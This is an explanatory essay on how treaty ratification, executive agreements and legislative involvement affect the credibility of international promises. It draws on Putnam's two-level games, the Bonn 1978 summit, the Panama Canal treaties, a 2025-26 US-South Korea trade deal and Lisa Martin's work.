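# Do Legislatures Make International Promises More Credible? Ratification, Statutes, Executive Agreements and Party-State Law

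## How governments make promises, and what makes a promise believable

States often promise each other that they will lower a tariff, scrap a class of missile or defend an ally. Many of these promises become international agreements, which create obligations under international law. No world police force can make a state keep its word, so the government that receives a promise has to judge for itself whether the other state will keep it. A credible commitment is a promise that others have good reason to expect its maker to keep, even when breaking it becomes tempting.

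In many countries, the government needs the approval of parliament, or of one chamber, before it can bind the state. This can be a nuisance for negotiators, but some political scientists think it is also an asset, because a promise approved by a legislature may be easier to believe than one that rests on a leader's word.

### The commitment problem

In 1954 the United States promised by treaty to defend Taiwan. Such a promise is attractive because it requires little when it is made, and may never require much more if it deters an attack. By 1978 this one had become harder to keep, because President Carter wanted diplomatic relations with the People's Republic of China, which claims Taiwan, and the treaty stood in the way. That December, according to the law review essay *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements* (2018), he announced that the treaty would end on 1 January 1980.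 He followed the treaty's own terms for leaving, so Taiwan lost the promise even though the United States had acted lawfully.

The commitment problem is that the best thing to promise today may not be the best thing to do later. Everyone can see that in advance, so the promise is less believable from the start, even if the person making it is sincere.

Economists call the same difficulty time inconsistency, and Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott shared the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics partly for their work on it. As Knowledge at Wharton describes their 1977 paper, a government announces a policy, people and companies adjust to the announcement, and their adjustments weaken the government's original reason for carrying the policy out. The prize's press release, quoted by Econlib, attributes the problem to policymakers' inability to commit themselves in advance. Something similar can happen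 between states. If a state makes a promise to get a neighbour to dismantle its missiles, it may have less reason to keep that promise once the missiles are gone.

Doubts about a promise come in four kinds, which are worth separating because a legislature might resolve one and leave the others unchanged.

A vote in parliament does not change whether a leader wants to keep a promise. Cope, Verdier and Versteeg (2021) point out in *The Global Evolution of Foreign Relations Law* that an executive who expects a large short-term gain from cheating may be willing to go through a difficult approval process and then cheat anyway.

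Whether a promise is believable depends partly on whether the leader can deliver on it. A president may sign a treaty in good faith that the legislature then rejects, as happened with the Treaty of Versailles after the First World War. Political scientists call this involuntary defection, to distinguish it from voluntary defection, in which a government could keep its word but chooses not to.

A promise is harder to believe if the next government might not keep it. Jimmy Carter signed SALT II, a nuclear arms treaty with the Soviet Union, in 1979. In 1982, as Bradley recounts in *Unratified Treaties, Domestic Politics, and the U.S. Constitution* (2007), Ronald Reagan's secretary of state told senators that the administration considered the treaty dead and had informed the Soviets. The American position had changed with the president, though neither man had changed his mind.

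Partners may not be able to tell whether a government intends to keep a promise, because the government has no good way of showing it or prefers to stay vague. George W. Bush's administration repeatedly attacked the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which the United States had signed under Bill Clinton, but it never sent the United Nations a formal notice disowning it. Bradley attributes this kind of ambiguity to an administration's two audiences: the other parties to the treaty, and the interest groups at home with their allies in Congress.

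### From negotiation to entry into force

A modern treaty usually passes through five steps: negotiation, signature, domestic approval, ratification and entry into force. The international rules for these steps are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a treaty about treaties. The United States never joined it. American courts and the executive branch nevertheless treat much of it as customary law, meaning law that grows out of the consistent practice of states, as Mulligan (2023), in *International Law and Agreements*, explains to members of Congress. (He also cites testimony that the Senate's view is cooler: in important respects, it holds, the Convention does not reflect custom.)

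The executive negotiates treaties in almost every country, and the United States Supreme Court has said that the president alone has the power to do so. The negotiators then sign the treaty, which fixes its text. Signature can bind a state if the parties want it to, but for most important treaties it does not. Under Article 18 of the United Nations convention, however, a state that has signed subject to ratification must not defeat the treaty's "object and purpose" until it has made clear that it will not join. How much this forbids is disputed. Bradley reads it as ruling out only acts that would substantially undermine the parties' ability to comply with or benefit from the treaty once they ratify.

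The gap between signing a treaty and being bound by it arose because of legislatures. When monarchs ruled most of the Western world, a signature was generally binding because the monarch could commit the country alone. "Ratification" then meant only the monarch's confirmation that the envoy had acted with authority. As constitutions began to require legislative consent, diplomats needed a pause after signing so that their governments could ask for it.

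The steps between signing and ratifying a treaty vary by country. In the United States, the president sends the treaty to the Senate, where it goes to the Committee on Foreign Relations. The committee can report it to the full Senate or take no action. Unlike a bill, a treaty does not expire when a Congress ends, so it can wait for decades. The United States signed the Geneva Protocol against chemical and biological weapons in 1925 and ratified it in 1975.

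If the treaty reaches a vote, it needs two thirds of the senators present. By approving it, the Senate gives its advice and consent, which permits the president to ratify the treaty, though the president may still decline. The Senate itself "has no power to ratify treaties," says Rynearson, a lawyer who drafted treaty conditions for senators, in the interview *Arthur J. Rynearson on the Senate in the Treaty-Making Process*. People often say that the Senate has "ratified" a treaty, an understandable mistake because senators vote on a document called a "resolution of ratification," as the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) explains. Senators can also attach reservations and other conditions to that resolution. A president who dislikes the conditions can drop the treaty but cannot ratify it without them, so the Senate's power to refuse also gives it some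 power over the content of the promise.

Ratification proper is an act directed at other states. The secretary of state prepares an instrument of ratification under the Great Seal, and the United States exchanges it with the other party or, for a treaty with many members, deposits it with whoever keeps the records, often the United Nations. The treaty may still not be in force. It takes effect on its own terms or, if it sets none, once all the negotiating states have consented. The treaty that created the International Criminal Court, for example, dates from 1998 but entered into force in 2002, when enough countries had ratified it. The United States had signed the treaty but not ratified it.

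### The American menu

The treaties described so far are what American lawyers call Article II treaties, after the article of the Constitution that contains the two-thirds rule. Most American agreements are instead executive agreements, the general name for binding agreements made without the Senate's two-thirds vote. The ALI Adviser's *Executive Agreements and Nonbinding Instruments in the U.S. Foreign Relations Law Restatement*, an extract from a draft summary of the law by the American Law Institute, gives a State Department count of 702 Article II treaties and 11,698 executive agreements from 1939 to 1989.

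| Form | Who approves it at home | Binding internationally? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | Two thirds of the senators present; the president then ratifies | Yes | 1954 defence treaty with Taiwan |
| Congressional-executive agreement, ex ante | Both houses of Congress, by a statute passed before the negotiation | Yes | Data-sharing agreements under the CLOUD Act of 2018 |
| Congressional-executive agreement, ex post | Both houses of Congress, by a statute passed after the negotiation | Yes | United States-Mexico-Canada trade agreement |
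| Sole executive agreement | The president alone | Yes | 1973 Vietnam peace agreement |
| Non-binding instrument | The executive branch alone | No | Islamabad memorandum with Iran, June 2026 |

(There is also a smaller class of executive agreements that rest on an earlier Article II treaty, such as the detailed arrangements for a military base.)

A study cited in the ALI Adviser extract found that 88.3 percent of the agreements concluded between 1946 and 1972 rested at least partly on a statute, and only 5.5 percent on presidential authority alone. The count therefore does not mean that presidents make nearly all their agreements without Congress. But a statute can be a weak form of approval. In ex ante agreements, which Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Treaties and International Agreements* (2020) describes as more common than ex post ones, Congress votes before there is any text to read.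 The Foreign Assistance Act of 1961, one of Mulligan's examples, lets the president provide aid to friendly countries "on such terms and conditions as he may determine." An agreement under that act has congressional authority, but it would be a stretch to say that Congress had examined the promise and endorsed it.

The sole executive agreement has a narrower reach, at least in theory, because the president can promise only what the president has the constitutional power to perform. The classic case is settling financial claims against a foreign government. The outer limit of that power is uncertain, and courts have said little about it. A non-binding instrument avoids the problem because it creates no legal obligation. It can still matter a good deal politically. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) notes that the State Department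 has cited the president's own authority for every such instrument in its published reports. Congress sometimes insists on reviewing these instruments anyway. A statute on Iran's nuclear programme required the president to submit any agreement for review, whether binding or not, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)* (2023). A separate reporting law now covers many of the agreements that never face a vote.

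In the United States, the executive mostly decides which form an international agreement takes. The State Department's *Negotiation and Conclusion* (2006), a chapter of its internal manual, lists eight factors for choosing between a treaty and another form. They include how far the agreement involves risks for the nation as a whole, what Congress would prefer, how formal the agreement should be, how long it should last and how quickly the government needs it. The list leaves the department a lot of discretion. When an American promise takes the form of a Senate treaty, it is often because a president chose that form, and a foreign government may try to infer something from the choice.

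### The same obligation abroad

Under international law, an executive agreement binds the United States as tightly as a treaty approved by the Senate under Article II of the Constitution. Article 2 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that international law governs, "whatever its particular designation." Senate-approved treaties, congressional-executive agreements and sole executive agreements all fit this definition, and a party must perform each of them in good faith.

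Under Article 27, a state cannot justify failing to perform by pointing to its own domestic law. If Congress never passes the statute needed to carry out an agreement, the United States is still in breach.

Article 46 contains one narrow exception. A state can argue that its consent was invalid because it broke its own rules about who may conclude treaties, but only if the violation was "manifest" and concerned a rule of fundamental importance. A violation is manifest if it would have been objectively evident to any state acting normally and in good faith. Suppose a president concluded a sole executive agreement on a subject that arguably required the Senate's consent, and a later president wanted to disown it on that ground. American lawyers disagree about which subjects require the Senate's consent, and courts have not settled the question, so it would be hard to argue that the mistake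 should have been obvious to a foreign ministry.

If two agreements have identical wording, other states have the same legal claim under both, even if 67 senators approved one and only the president approved the other. If the Senate-approved agreement is more believable, the extra credibility must come from American politics and law: who has publicly backed the promise, which courts and agencies will apply it, and who can undo it.

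A state can leave a treaty without breaking it. Under Article 54, it may leave in whatever way the treaty allows, or with the consent of all the parties. If the treaty has no exit clause, the presumption under Article 56 is that a state cannot leave, unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to. In those cases the state must give at least twelve months' notice. Many promises therefore come with a lawful way out, as Taiwan discovered, which is a risk to a partner even when the promise is binding.

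### Two vetoes and a puzzle

An entry veto is the power of a domestic body to stop the state from joining an agreement, and an exit veto is the power to stop it from leaving. A country can have one without the other, though people often confuse them because both give a legislature a say over treaties.

The Senate has a strong veto over entering Article II treaties, since 34 members can block one when all 100 are present. The British Parliament's veto is weaker. Cope and colleagues describe a 2010 statute that requires the government to lay a treaty before Parliament for at least twenty-one days. Parliament does not have to vote in favour, but if the House of Commons votes against, the government may not ratify, though it can try again later. The American Constitution contains no rule on who may end a treaty. *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements* argues that the law should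 follow a "mirror principle," under which leaving a treaty would take the same degree of legislative approval as joining it did, but presidents have mostly acted otherwise. *Separation of Powers, Treaty-Making, and Treaty Withdrawal*, a survey of 101 countries from 1815 to 2013, found a sustained trend towards parliamentary involvement in making treaties and, more recently, new limits in several countries on the executive's freedom to leave them.

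An exit veto can make a promise more credible by making it harder for future leaders to withdraw. It is less clear how an entry veto helps, since it operates before the promise exists and its most visible effect is to prevent promises. The Senate rarely defeats a treaty outright, but the threat of defeat can be enough to stop one. Clinton signed the Convention on the Rights of the Child in 1995 but never submitted it to the Senate, apparently because he expected to lose. Cope and colleagues note that a burdensome approval process may lead an executive to pass up treaties that would benefit the country because they aren't worth the trouble to the executive personally.

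Yet the difficulty of winning approval might be what makes the approved promises believable. A leader who intended to cheat would have less reason to go through the process. A partner who watches a treaty win approval also learns that the leader can win the vote and that the promise has supporters outside the leader's own office. A body that can block promises may therefore make a state less likely to conclude them but more likely to keep those it does conclude.

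It is hard to establish whether legislative approval really makes promises more credible. Countries do not seem to have adopted these rules for the sake of credibility. Using data on 108 countries over nearly two centuries, Cope and colleagues found that legal tradition and colonial history explain most of the choices and strategic design explains little, though they note that the rules might still help whatever their origin. Selection is another problem. If a senate approved only treaties that every plausible future government would want to keep, those treaties would have a superb record of compliance, but the vote would have caused none of it. Anyone who finds that legislated promises last longer has to work out how much of the difference arises because approval holds governments to their word, and how much because legislatures reject doubtful promises.

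## Two-level games: bargaining abroad while needing approval at home

A government that negotiates a treaty must also bargain at home with legislators, ministries and interest groups that can block the treaty or refuse to carry it out. Theories of international relations have often omitted this domestic bargaining and treated each state as a single actor with one set of wishes. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam 1988) combines the two negotiations in a "two-level game". The head of government faces foreign leaders at one table and party figures, members of parliament and lobbyists at another. A concession that satisfies foreign leaders may get the leader removed from office at home. The leader also can't give the two groups different answers for long, because in the end "either energy prices rise or they don't."

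Putnam splits the process into two stages. At Level I, the negotiators bargain and reach a tentative agreement. At Level II, people in each country decide whether to accept it. He calls this stage ratification, using the word much more broadly than lawyers do to cover any domestic decision that an agreement needs, with or without a formal vote. If a debtor government promises the International Monetary Fund an austerity programme and the trade unions refuse to cooperate, ratification has failed in Putnam's sense.

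Negotiation and ratification overlap in practice. Negotiators consult at home before they start, and fear of rejection can end the talks before anyone votes. Putnam's example is the plan by the United States and Iran in the 1980s to trade arms for hostages. Both governments seem to have wanted the deal, but the talks collapsed as soon as the public learned of them.

### The win-set

A win-set is the set of all agreements that would gain the necessary approval at home in a yes-or-no vote. Two governments can agree only on something that lies in both win-sets. Putnam assumes a yes-or-no vote because both countries must approve the same text, so an amendment by one legislature reopens the negotiation. Legislators therefore have to compare the deal with no deal, and some will vote for a text they dislike. Putnam acknowledges that the Senate's practice of attaching reservations to treaties strains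 the assumption of a yes-or-no vote somewhat.

Suppose two states are negotiating over how far the first will cut its weapons, on a scale from 0 (no cuts) to 100 (complete disarmament). The second state will accept any cut of 40 or more. In the first state's legislature, a simple majority would approve a cut of up to 60, two thirds would approve up to 45, and all members would approve up to 30.

| Approval rule in the first state | Largest cut its legislature would approve | Deals acceptable to both states |
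|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 60 | 40 to 60 |
| Two thirds | 45 | 40 to 45 |
| Unanimity | 30 | None |

Raising the requirement from a simple majority to two thirds rules out every deal above 45, which are the deals the first state likes least. If the negotiators always settle in the middle of the available range, the first state's cut falls from 50 to 42.5, so it gets a better bargain without offering anything in return. Under unanimity, however, no deal is possible because the legislature's maximum of 30 is below the other side's minimum of 40.

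### What makes a win-set large or small

Putnam identifies three influences on the size of a win-set: domestic preferences and coalitions, political institutions, and the negotiators' own strategies.

People who expect to lose little if talks fail can be choosier about the agreements they support. Putnam thinks most citizens of large, self-sufficient countries such as the United States are in this position, and he predicts that such countries will make fewer international agreements and drive harder bargains in the ones they do make. Public controversy often draws in people who worry less about failure, which is one reason diplomats like secrecy.

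On some issues, people at home broadly want the same thing and disagree only about how hard to push for it. An American negotiator was unlikely to hear complaints that an arms treaty cut Soviet weapons too deeply. On other issues, people want different things. In 1919, some American opponents of the Treaty of Versailles thought it was too harsh on the losing side, while others thought it was too lenient. Putnam shows that this second kind of division can make an international agreement easier to reach.

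In his example, a country can accept agreement A, agreement B or neither. Forty-five percent of voters would accept only A, and another 45 percent would accept only B. The remaining 10 percent prefer B but would take A over no agreement. Whichever agreement the government brings home, these voters join its supporters to approve it with 55 percent, so both agreements are in the win-set.

In a more united country, 90 percent might want A and reject B, with the same flexible 10 percent. A would pass unanimously, while B would get only 10 percent. The divided country can accept either deal and the united country only A, so a foreign government has a better chance of reaching an agreement with the divided one. The divided country could lose this advantage by giving its negotiators binding instructions. B beats A by 55 to 45 in a direct contest, so voters would tell the negotiators to get B, and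 there would be no deal if the other side would offer only A.

Approval rules are the most obvious institutional influence on the size of the win-set, as the weapons example shows, but informal practices also affect it. Strong discipline in the governing party enlarges the win-set because the leader can count on the votes. A habit of seeking very broad consensus, which Putnam attributes to Japan, shrinks it.

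Negotiators can also enlarge a win-set by offering favours in return for votes. The Carter White House offered public works projects and other inducements to wavering senators to get the Panama Canal treaties approved. Putnam advises judging a concession by the votes it changes rather than by its value to the country as a whole. A small favour to an undecided legislator can help a treaty more than a large favour to one who already supports it.

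### Bonn, 1978

Putnam developed these ideas from the 1978 economic summit in Bonn. The United States wanted West Germany and Japan to stimulate their economies and help the rest of the West recover from the first oil shock. The Germans and Japanese did not see why careful economic managers should bail out spendthrifts, and many governments resented how much oil America imported. At the summit, Chancellor Helmut Schmidt agreed to a stimulus worth 1 percent of West Germany's national product. Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda promised new efforts to reach 7 percent growth in Japan. Jimmy Carter promised to remove controls on American oil prices by the end of 1980.

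In all three countries, some people already wanted what the foreign governments were demanding but could not get it on their own. The trade unions and some of Schmidt's officials favoured a stimulus, but the finance ministry and the central bank opposed it. Schmidt acted reluctant and, in Putnam's phrase, "let himself be pushed." In Tokyo, business interests and the trade ministry used American pressure as an argument against the finance ministry. American negotiators sometimes asked their foreign counterparts to press the United States harder on oil. Putnam concludes that the foreign pressure was necessary but would have failed without these domestic allies.

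The summit also changed the available options. A politician who opposed higher oil prices might have accepted them in return for more export jobs, but those jobs depended on faster growth abroad, so no domestic bargain could supply them. Putnam uses the term synergistic linkage for an international deal that creates an option domestic politics could not have produced, leading some people to change their votes without changing their preferences.

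Carter kept the promise he made at Bonn to raise American oil prices, though slowly, even though the agreement seemed to make cheating easy. It did not specify the order in which the parties would act, and the Germans and Japanese had irreversibly carried out their parts more than six months before Carter acted. In April 1979 he chose to remove price controls gradually, so that American prices would reach world levels by October 1981, after the presidential election. Putnam argues that the promise was credible because breaking it would have had high political and diplomatic costs.

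Carter did all this through administrative powers he already had, without a vote in Congress, where opponents had blocked the removal of oil price controls under Nixon, Ford and Carter himself. His partners had some reason to believe him because he had promised something he could do alone. A legislature's approval makes a promise easier to deliver only if the promise depends on the legislature.

### Two ways to break a promise

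Putnam introduced the distinction between voluntary defection, or cheating, and involuntary defection, which happens when a government cannot win approval at home for what it promised. He argued that fear of involuntary defection can damage cooperation as badly as fear of cheating. In the 1960s, American trade negotiators agreed to abolish the "American Selling Price," a method of valuing certain imports for customs, but Congress refused to go along. Between 1985 and 1987, German officials hesitated to coordinate economic policy with the United States because they doubted that Ronald Reagan could get his promised cut in the budget deficit through the political system, even if he was sincere.

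The prospect of retaliation may deter a leader who is tempted to cheat, but it does little for one who lacks the votes at home. A country can address that second problem by changing how it approves agreements. After the customs dispute, Congress passed a trade act in 1974 that guaranteed a yes-or-no vote on future trade deals. The act also created committees through which industries could advise the negotiators during the talks, so that fewer of them would be surprised and angry at the end.

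Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a defection was voluntary or involuntary, and a government that has changed its mind has an incentive to blame its legislature. Even the Treaty of Versailles is not a clear case of involuntary defection. Putnam cites evidence that perhaps 80 percent of the American public and the Senate would have accepted the treaty with certain reservations, and that Britain and France could have accepted them too. Woodrow Wilson rejected the reservations, in effect vetoing a version of his own treaty that he could have ratified.

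Executives blocked cooperation in other cases too. In *Do States Play Signaling Games?*, Walsh (2007) studied the American response to Mikhail Gorbachev's overtures at the end of the Cold War. President George H. W. Bush and the Democrats in Congress held similar views on political cooperation, and it went ahead. The Democrats wanted to give much more economic help than Bush did, but he was able to stop them. An account of two-level games should therefore include cases where the legislature wants more cooperation than the executive.

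Ratification failures also depend on uncertainty. Putnam notes that if negotiators knew exactly what each legislature would accept, they would never submit a deal that was going to lose. Later formal models of two-level games support this.

### Does it help to have tied hands?

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator's power often comes from "a manifest inability to make concessions." One of his examples, which Putnam quotes, is an American administration that negotiates under limits set by law. The foreign government can see the limits and knows that the negotiators cannot exceed them. The two-thirds rule gets the first state a smaller cut in the weapons example in the same way. Schelling also warned that a position can be too firm for the other side to meet, as happens under unanimity.

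The advantage is smaller if both sides have it. Suppose the first state's legislature will accept cuts up to 55, while the second's insists on at least 45. The range of possible deals is then 45 to 55, and its middle is still 50, as it was under the first state's simple majority rule. In formal models, constraints on both sides likewise lead to fairly even bargains. If both legislatures are stricter, there may be no bargain. A first state that will accept no more than 45 cannot make a deal with a second that demands 50, although either could have done well against a more flexible opponent.

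Schelling's argument also requires the other side to believe in the constraint. A British diplomat quoted by Putnam called complaining about one's parliament "the natural thing to say at the beginning of a tough negotiation," so the complaint is weak evidence that the constraint is real. Governments are also bad at judging each other's politics. The negotiators at Bonn were usually wrong about the domestic situation in the other countries, and most of the Americans did not see what Schmidt was doing.

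Peter Evans concluded from the case studies in *Double-Edged Diplomacy* (1993), which he edited with Harold Jacobson and Putnam, that leaders seldom tried to tie their own hands and that the tactic seldom worked when they did. A leader who inherits a difficult legislature may still gain from it, but deliberately creating constraints seems to be harder than Schelling's logic suggests.

A small win-set can make a promise less credible even when it improves the terms of the deal. In the weapons example, the deal was a cut of 50 under simple majority and a cut of 42.5 under the two-thirds rule. Suppose legislators become slightly more hostile between signature and the vote, so that each limit falls by 5 points. The limit under simple majority drops from 60 to 55, so the cut of 50 still passes. The cut of 42.5 was better for the first state but closer to its limit, so it fails when that limit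 drops from 45 to 40.

Putnam points out that uncertainty about ratification makes an agreement less valuable to the other side, which will then demand more generous terms. It may even pretend to have doubts to get them. Doubts about ratification can therefore cancel the bargaining advantage that, by Schelling's logic, a negotiator gains from a difficult legislature.

A negotiator does best by persuading the other side that the legislature will certainly approve this deal but will probably reject one that is any worse for its own country. Putnam calls this a "kinky" win-set. Carter tried to create that impression before Bonn. He sent Senator Robert Byrd to see the Germans, then discussed his political problems with Schmidt at length to convince him that removing oil price controls immediately was impossible but that removing them by 1981 was feasible. A legislator is a useful messenger because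 he can speak about both what the legislature would reject and the votes available for a deal.

Putnam is fairly pessimistic about the American system. He thinks the separation of powers strengthens American negotiators but reduces the scope for cooperation and makes potential partners warier. The political scientist Lisa Martin later disputed such pessimism, arguing that legislatures make commitments more credible. Putnam's model mostly concerns whether a leader can get a promised agreement ratified. It ends there, so it explains little about what a later government will do with a treaty it inherits.

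### The Panama Canal treaties

The United States had controlled the Panama Canal since it opened in 1914, and in the 1970s American officials negotiated with Panama's ruler, Omar Torrijos, over giving up the canal. They used the Senate much as Schelling would have recommended. The secretary of state warned the Panamanians several times that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty, and President Carter wrote to Torrijos that further American concessions would seriously threaten the treaty's chances.

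Senate opposition may have helped Carter get better terms, but it also made the treaties harder to approve. Putnam counts the Panama negotiations among those in which people at home broadly want the same thing, so the American negotiators could not expect to find many allies in Panama, although they had found some in Germany and Japan. Public controversy seems to have reduced the room for compromise on both sides. In 1978 the Senate approved each of the two treaties by 68 votes to 32, one more than the minimum. If two senators had switched their votes from yes to no, either treaty would have failed, and Carter would have defected involuntarily after years of negotiation.

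Torrijos's weak political position also gave the United States a reason to settle. The Americans believed that delay endangered him and that Panama without him would probably be an impossible partner. Domestic trouble can help a leader in negotiations when the likely replacement would be harder to deal with.

The United States handed over the Panama Canal at the end of 1999, almost nineteen years after Carter left office. The promise survived several changes of president, but the two-level model does not explain why. Senate approval may have helped, or later presidents may have had little to gain from reopening the dispute.

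### Ratification without democracy

Ratification in Putnam's sense does not require a democracy. His examples include Japan in 1930, where a reading of the constitution gave the military a special role in ratifying the London Naval Treaty. Any group that can block or wreck an agreement has something like a vote, and the analyst has to estimate its weight.

Putnam expects leaders who are well insulated from domestic pressure to have larger win-sets, and so to reach agreements more easily. But this insulation also weakens their bargaining position, because a diplomat from an entrenched dictatorship can't convincingly say that public opinion rules out a concession. After the 1954 talks to settle the territorial dispute between Italy and Yugoslavia over Trieste, the Yugoslav negotiator dismissed the problem of persuading discontented Slovenes because "the government can always influence public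 opinion if it wants to." The weak Italian government told the mediators that it could lose an election unless they did something for it in Trieste, and the British negotiator recalled that this almost always worked.

A dictator's promise should therefore carry less risk of involuntary defection, provided that the dictator is in control. But the dictator may also be free to break the promise without anyone's permission. Putnam's argument about dictatorships concerns reaching agreements and dividing the gains, so it leaves open whether institutions in a party-state such as China can reduce the risk of deliberate defection.

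### South Korea's trade deal

A recent dispute between the United States and South Korea shows how a legislature's delay can become a reason for the other side to threaten a deal. In 2025 the Trump administration wanted South Korea to put $350 billion into American industries in return for lower tariffs. That September, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea's President Lee tells TIME he 'would have been impeached'* (2025), President Lee Jae Myung said he would have lost office that way if he had accepted the American terms as they stood. This is a classic claim to have tied hands. (His own party held a majority in the National Assembly, so the danger was perhaps less immediate than it sounded.)

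The two governments signed a memorandum in November 2025. The United States would cut tariffs on Korean goods from 25 to 15 percent, and South Korea would invest the $350 billion at no more than $20 billion a year. Japan's similar agreement had no annual limit. The Korea Economic Institute's *Understanding the $350 Billion MOU Putting Seoul Under Pressure* (2026) traces the limit to fears that large outflows would weaken the Korean currency, which gives less reason to credit Lee's domestic constraints for the better terms. The institute, a registered agent of a South Korean public body, also points out that the memorandum is not legally binding and that the threat of tariffs enforces it.

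South Korea's parties then argued over whether the Assembly had to ratify the memorandum. The opposition People Power Party said the constitution required ratification because of the cost. It also wanted to keep ratification as leverage over Washington, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Youngbae*, an argument similar to Schelling's. The ruling Democratic Party wanted to carry out the investments through an ordinary statute instead. Its floor spokesperson warned that with ratification "only Korea ends up being legally bound," because the United States had changed its tariffs by executive order (The Korea Times, *Seoul says US tariff agreement already in force without legislative passage*, 2026).

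The ruling party submitted its bill on 26 November, and the United States backdated the tariff cut to the start of that month. The bill then sat in committee, and on 26 January 2026 Trump announced that he was raising the rate back to 25 percent because the Assembly had not approved the deal (Boak and Kim 2026, *Trump threatens to hike tariffs on South Korea*). South Korean officials treated the delay as normal legislative business and replied that the memorandum required them only to submit the bill, which they had done. A clearer text might have specified which domestic steps South Korea had promised and by when.

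Trump's threat of higher tariffs increased the pressure on the opposition to let the bill through, according to AP's *South Korean lawmakers pass law to manage Seoul's pledge of $350 billion* (2026). Putnam calls foreign pressure that changes politics at home "reverberation." The threat made having no agreement worse for South Korea, which should enlarge its win-set, and on 12 March the Assembly passed the act by 226 votes to 8. One opponent said that South Korea could not be Trump's "money machine." Legislators were choosing between the bill and the risk of higher tariffs, so the lopsided vote does not show that they liked the bargain.

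The statute made it easier for South Korea to keep its promise by setting up a public corporation to fund and manage the investments. Ko (2026) reported in *Korea begins US investment but trade pressure persists* that by October the country had invested the first $2.4 billion in a power plant project in Texas. Trump was nevertheless threatening higher tariffs again, this time while pressing Seoul to join a gas project in Alaska. South Korea's legislature had reduced doubts about its own country's promise but could do little about doubts that the United States would keep its side of the deal.

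In February the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that Trump had imposed under emergency powers, and his administration began rebuilding them under other laws. It opened a new trade investigation covering South Korea hours before the Assembly voted. As of late November, the administration still planned to keep to the agreed limit. The Korea Times' *US proposes excess capacity tariffs on Korean goods within agreed 15% ceiling* (2026) describes a proposal to add up to 2.5 percentage points to an existing tariff of 12.5 percent, for a total of at most 15 percent. So far the United States has kept to the limit without a vote in Congress, although Trump has repeatedly threatened to exceed it.

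The wider deal also includes American support for South Korean nuclear-powered submarines and a path towards civilian uranium enrichment. Delays in the investments have already held up talks on these parts. After the Democrats' landslide in the November midterm elections, Ji (2026) wrote in *Seoul's deal with Trump now hinges on two powers in Washington* that divided government in the United States could make both sides of the deal harder to deliver. South Korea may now have the same worry about Congress that Trump had about South Korea's legislature.

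## Lisa Martin's argument that legislatures make commitments more credible

In *Democratic Commitments* (2000), Lisa Martin argued that involving the legislature makes a government's international commitments more credible. This is nearly the opposite of Putnam's view, in which a legislature that must approve a deal mostly creates doubt about whether the deal will survive. Carrying out an agreement usually takes years, and in a democracy the legislature controls much of that work, whether or not anyone consulted it beforehand. A foreign partner should therefore want to find out early whether the government will have the legislature's support.

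In a review also titled *Democratic Commitments*, Alm and Burkhart identify two central questions in Lisa Martin's book: why legislatures influence foreign policy more in some cases than in others, and how their participation affects a state's ability to make commitments. Martin limited her answers to established democracies.

### From control at home to trust abroad

Martin looks for legislatures' influence when agreements are carried out rather than when they are negotiated, because legislatures pass the laws and vote the money. A president can agree to ship wheat or lower a tariff, but Congress has to fund the wheat and change the tariff law. In Martin's view, an executive who keeps legislators out of the talks still has to deal with them later. She used regression analysis to test this on the American choice between Senate treaties and executive agreements, and concluded that presidents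 do not manage to evade Congress by making executive agreements. Her argument does not cover promises that an executive can carry out alone, such as Carter's on oil prices.

When legislators take part regularly, their hearings, questions and votes also show which promises have support. Martin describes the relationship between the executive and the legislature as an exchange that can benefit both. The executive gives legislators some influence over what the country promises, and legislators supply the votes needed to carry out those promises. An executive who expects to need those votes will drop some promises and change others before offering them abroad.

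A deal that legislators helped to shape is harder to reverse. A legislator from a farming district who won a clause on grain exports would lose it if the agreement collapsed, and if she had defended the agreement in public, she would have to explain why she turned against it. This is probably the weakest step in the argument over long periods, because elections replace the people who made the bargain and their successors may not feel bound by it.

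Finally, Martin predicts more cooperation as well as more believable promises, because foreign partners observe all this and respond to it. Suppose a partner must spend 6 to prepare for a deal and will gain 10 if the other state keeps its word. On average, the deal is worth making only if the other state is more than 60 percent likely to do so. If regular participation by legislators raises that likelihood from 50 to 80 percent, the partner will accept a deal it would otherwise have refused. However, promises could become more reliable without any increase in cooperation if governments misread each other's politics, as they often did at Bonn.

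### Why the involvement has to be regular

Martin's argument applies to institutionalised participation, not to every intervention by a legislature. Participation is institutionalised when settled procedures let everyone know in advance when legislators will be involved and what they can do. A legislature that ignores a negotiation and then refuses to fund the agreement has plenty of power, but the country's partners learn about its objections too late to do anything about them.

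The 1974 trade act, which followed the dispute over the American Selling Price, made it possible for America's trading partners to see when Congress would decide on a deal and on what terms. Congress kept its full power to refuse. South Korea's tariff deal of 2025 is closer to the American pattern before the act, since the parties in Seoul were still arguing about the procedure after the signing.

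Procedures of this kind take legislators time and effort. Martin's Delegation Hypothesis is that legislators set them up when their interests conflict with the executive's, because legislators who trust the executive can leave foreign policy to the executive.

This makes legislative influence hard to measure. A parliament that rarely objects may be powerless, or it may be content because ministers anticipated what it wanted. Martin rightly warns against judging influence by counting votes and amendments. But if both activity and inactivity can be signs of influence, almost any legislative behaviour will fit the theory, so the better tests are based on what happened to the promises.

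### Sanctions, food aid and European law

A state that asks others to join its economic sanctions is promising to keep them in place. A country that joins gives up trade, and it loses most if the state that recruited it then resumes trading. Martin compared American sanctions under different patterns of party control. Alm and Burkhart report that she found substantial differences in how Congress behaved. Conflict between the branches led Congress to take a formal role in sanctions policy, and she argues that this made the American commitment more credible and brought more cooperation from other countries.

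Martin's outcome here is cooperation between the states imposing sanctions, not success in changing the target's behaviour. Statistical studies have repeatedly found either no relationship between the two or a negative one. South Africa was also an outlier that needed its own explanation.

Another of her cases is China's most-favoured-nation status, which meant that Chinese goods faced ordinary American tariffs. In the 1990s the president had to renew it every year, and Congress could vote to disapprove. Such regular involvement by the legislature can make a threat to withdraw a benefit more believable, but it can also make the promise of that benefit less secure.

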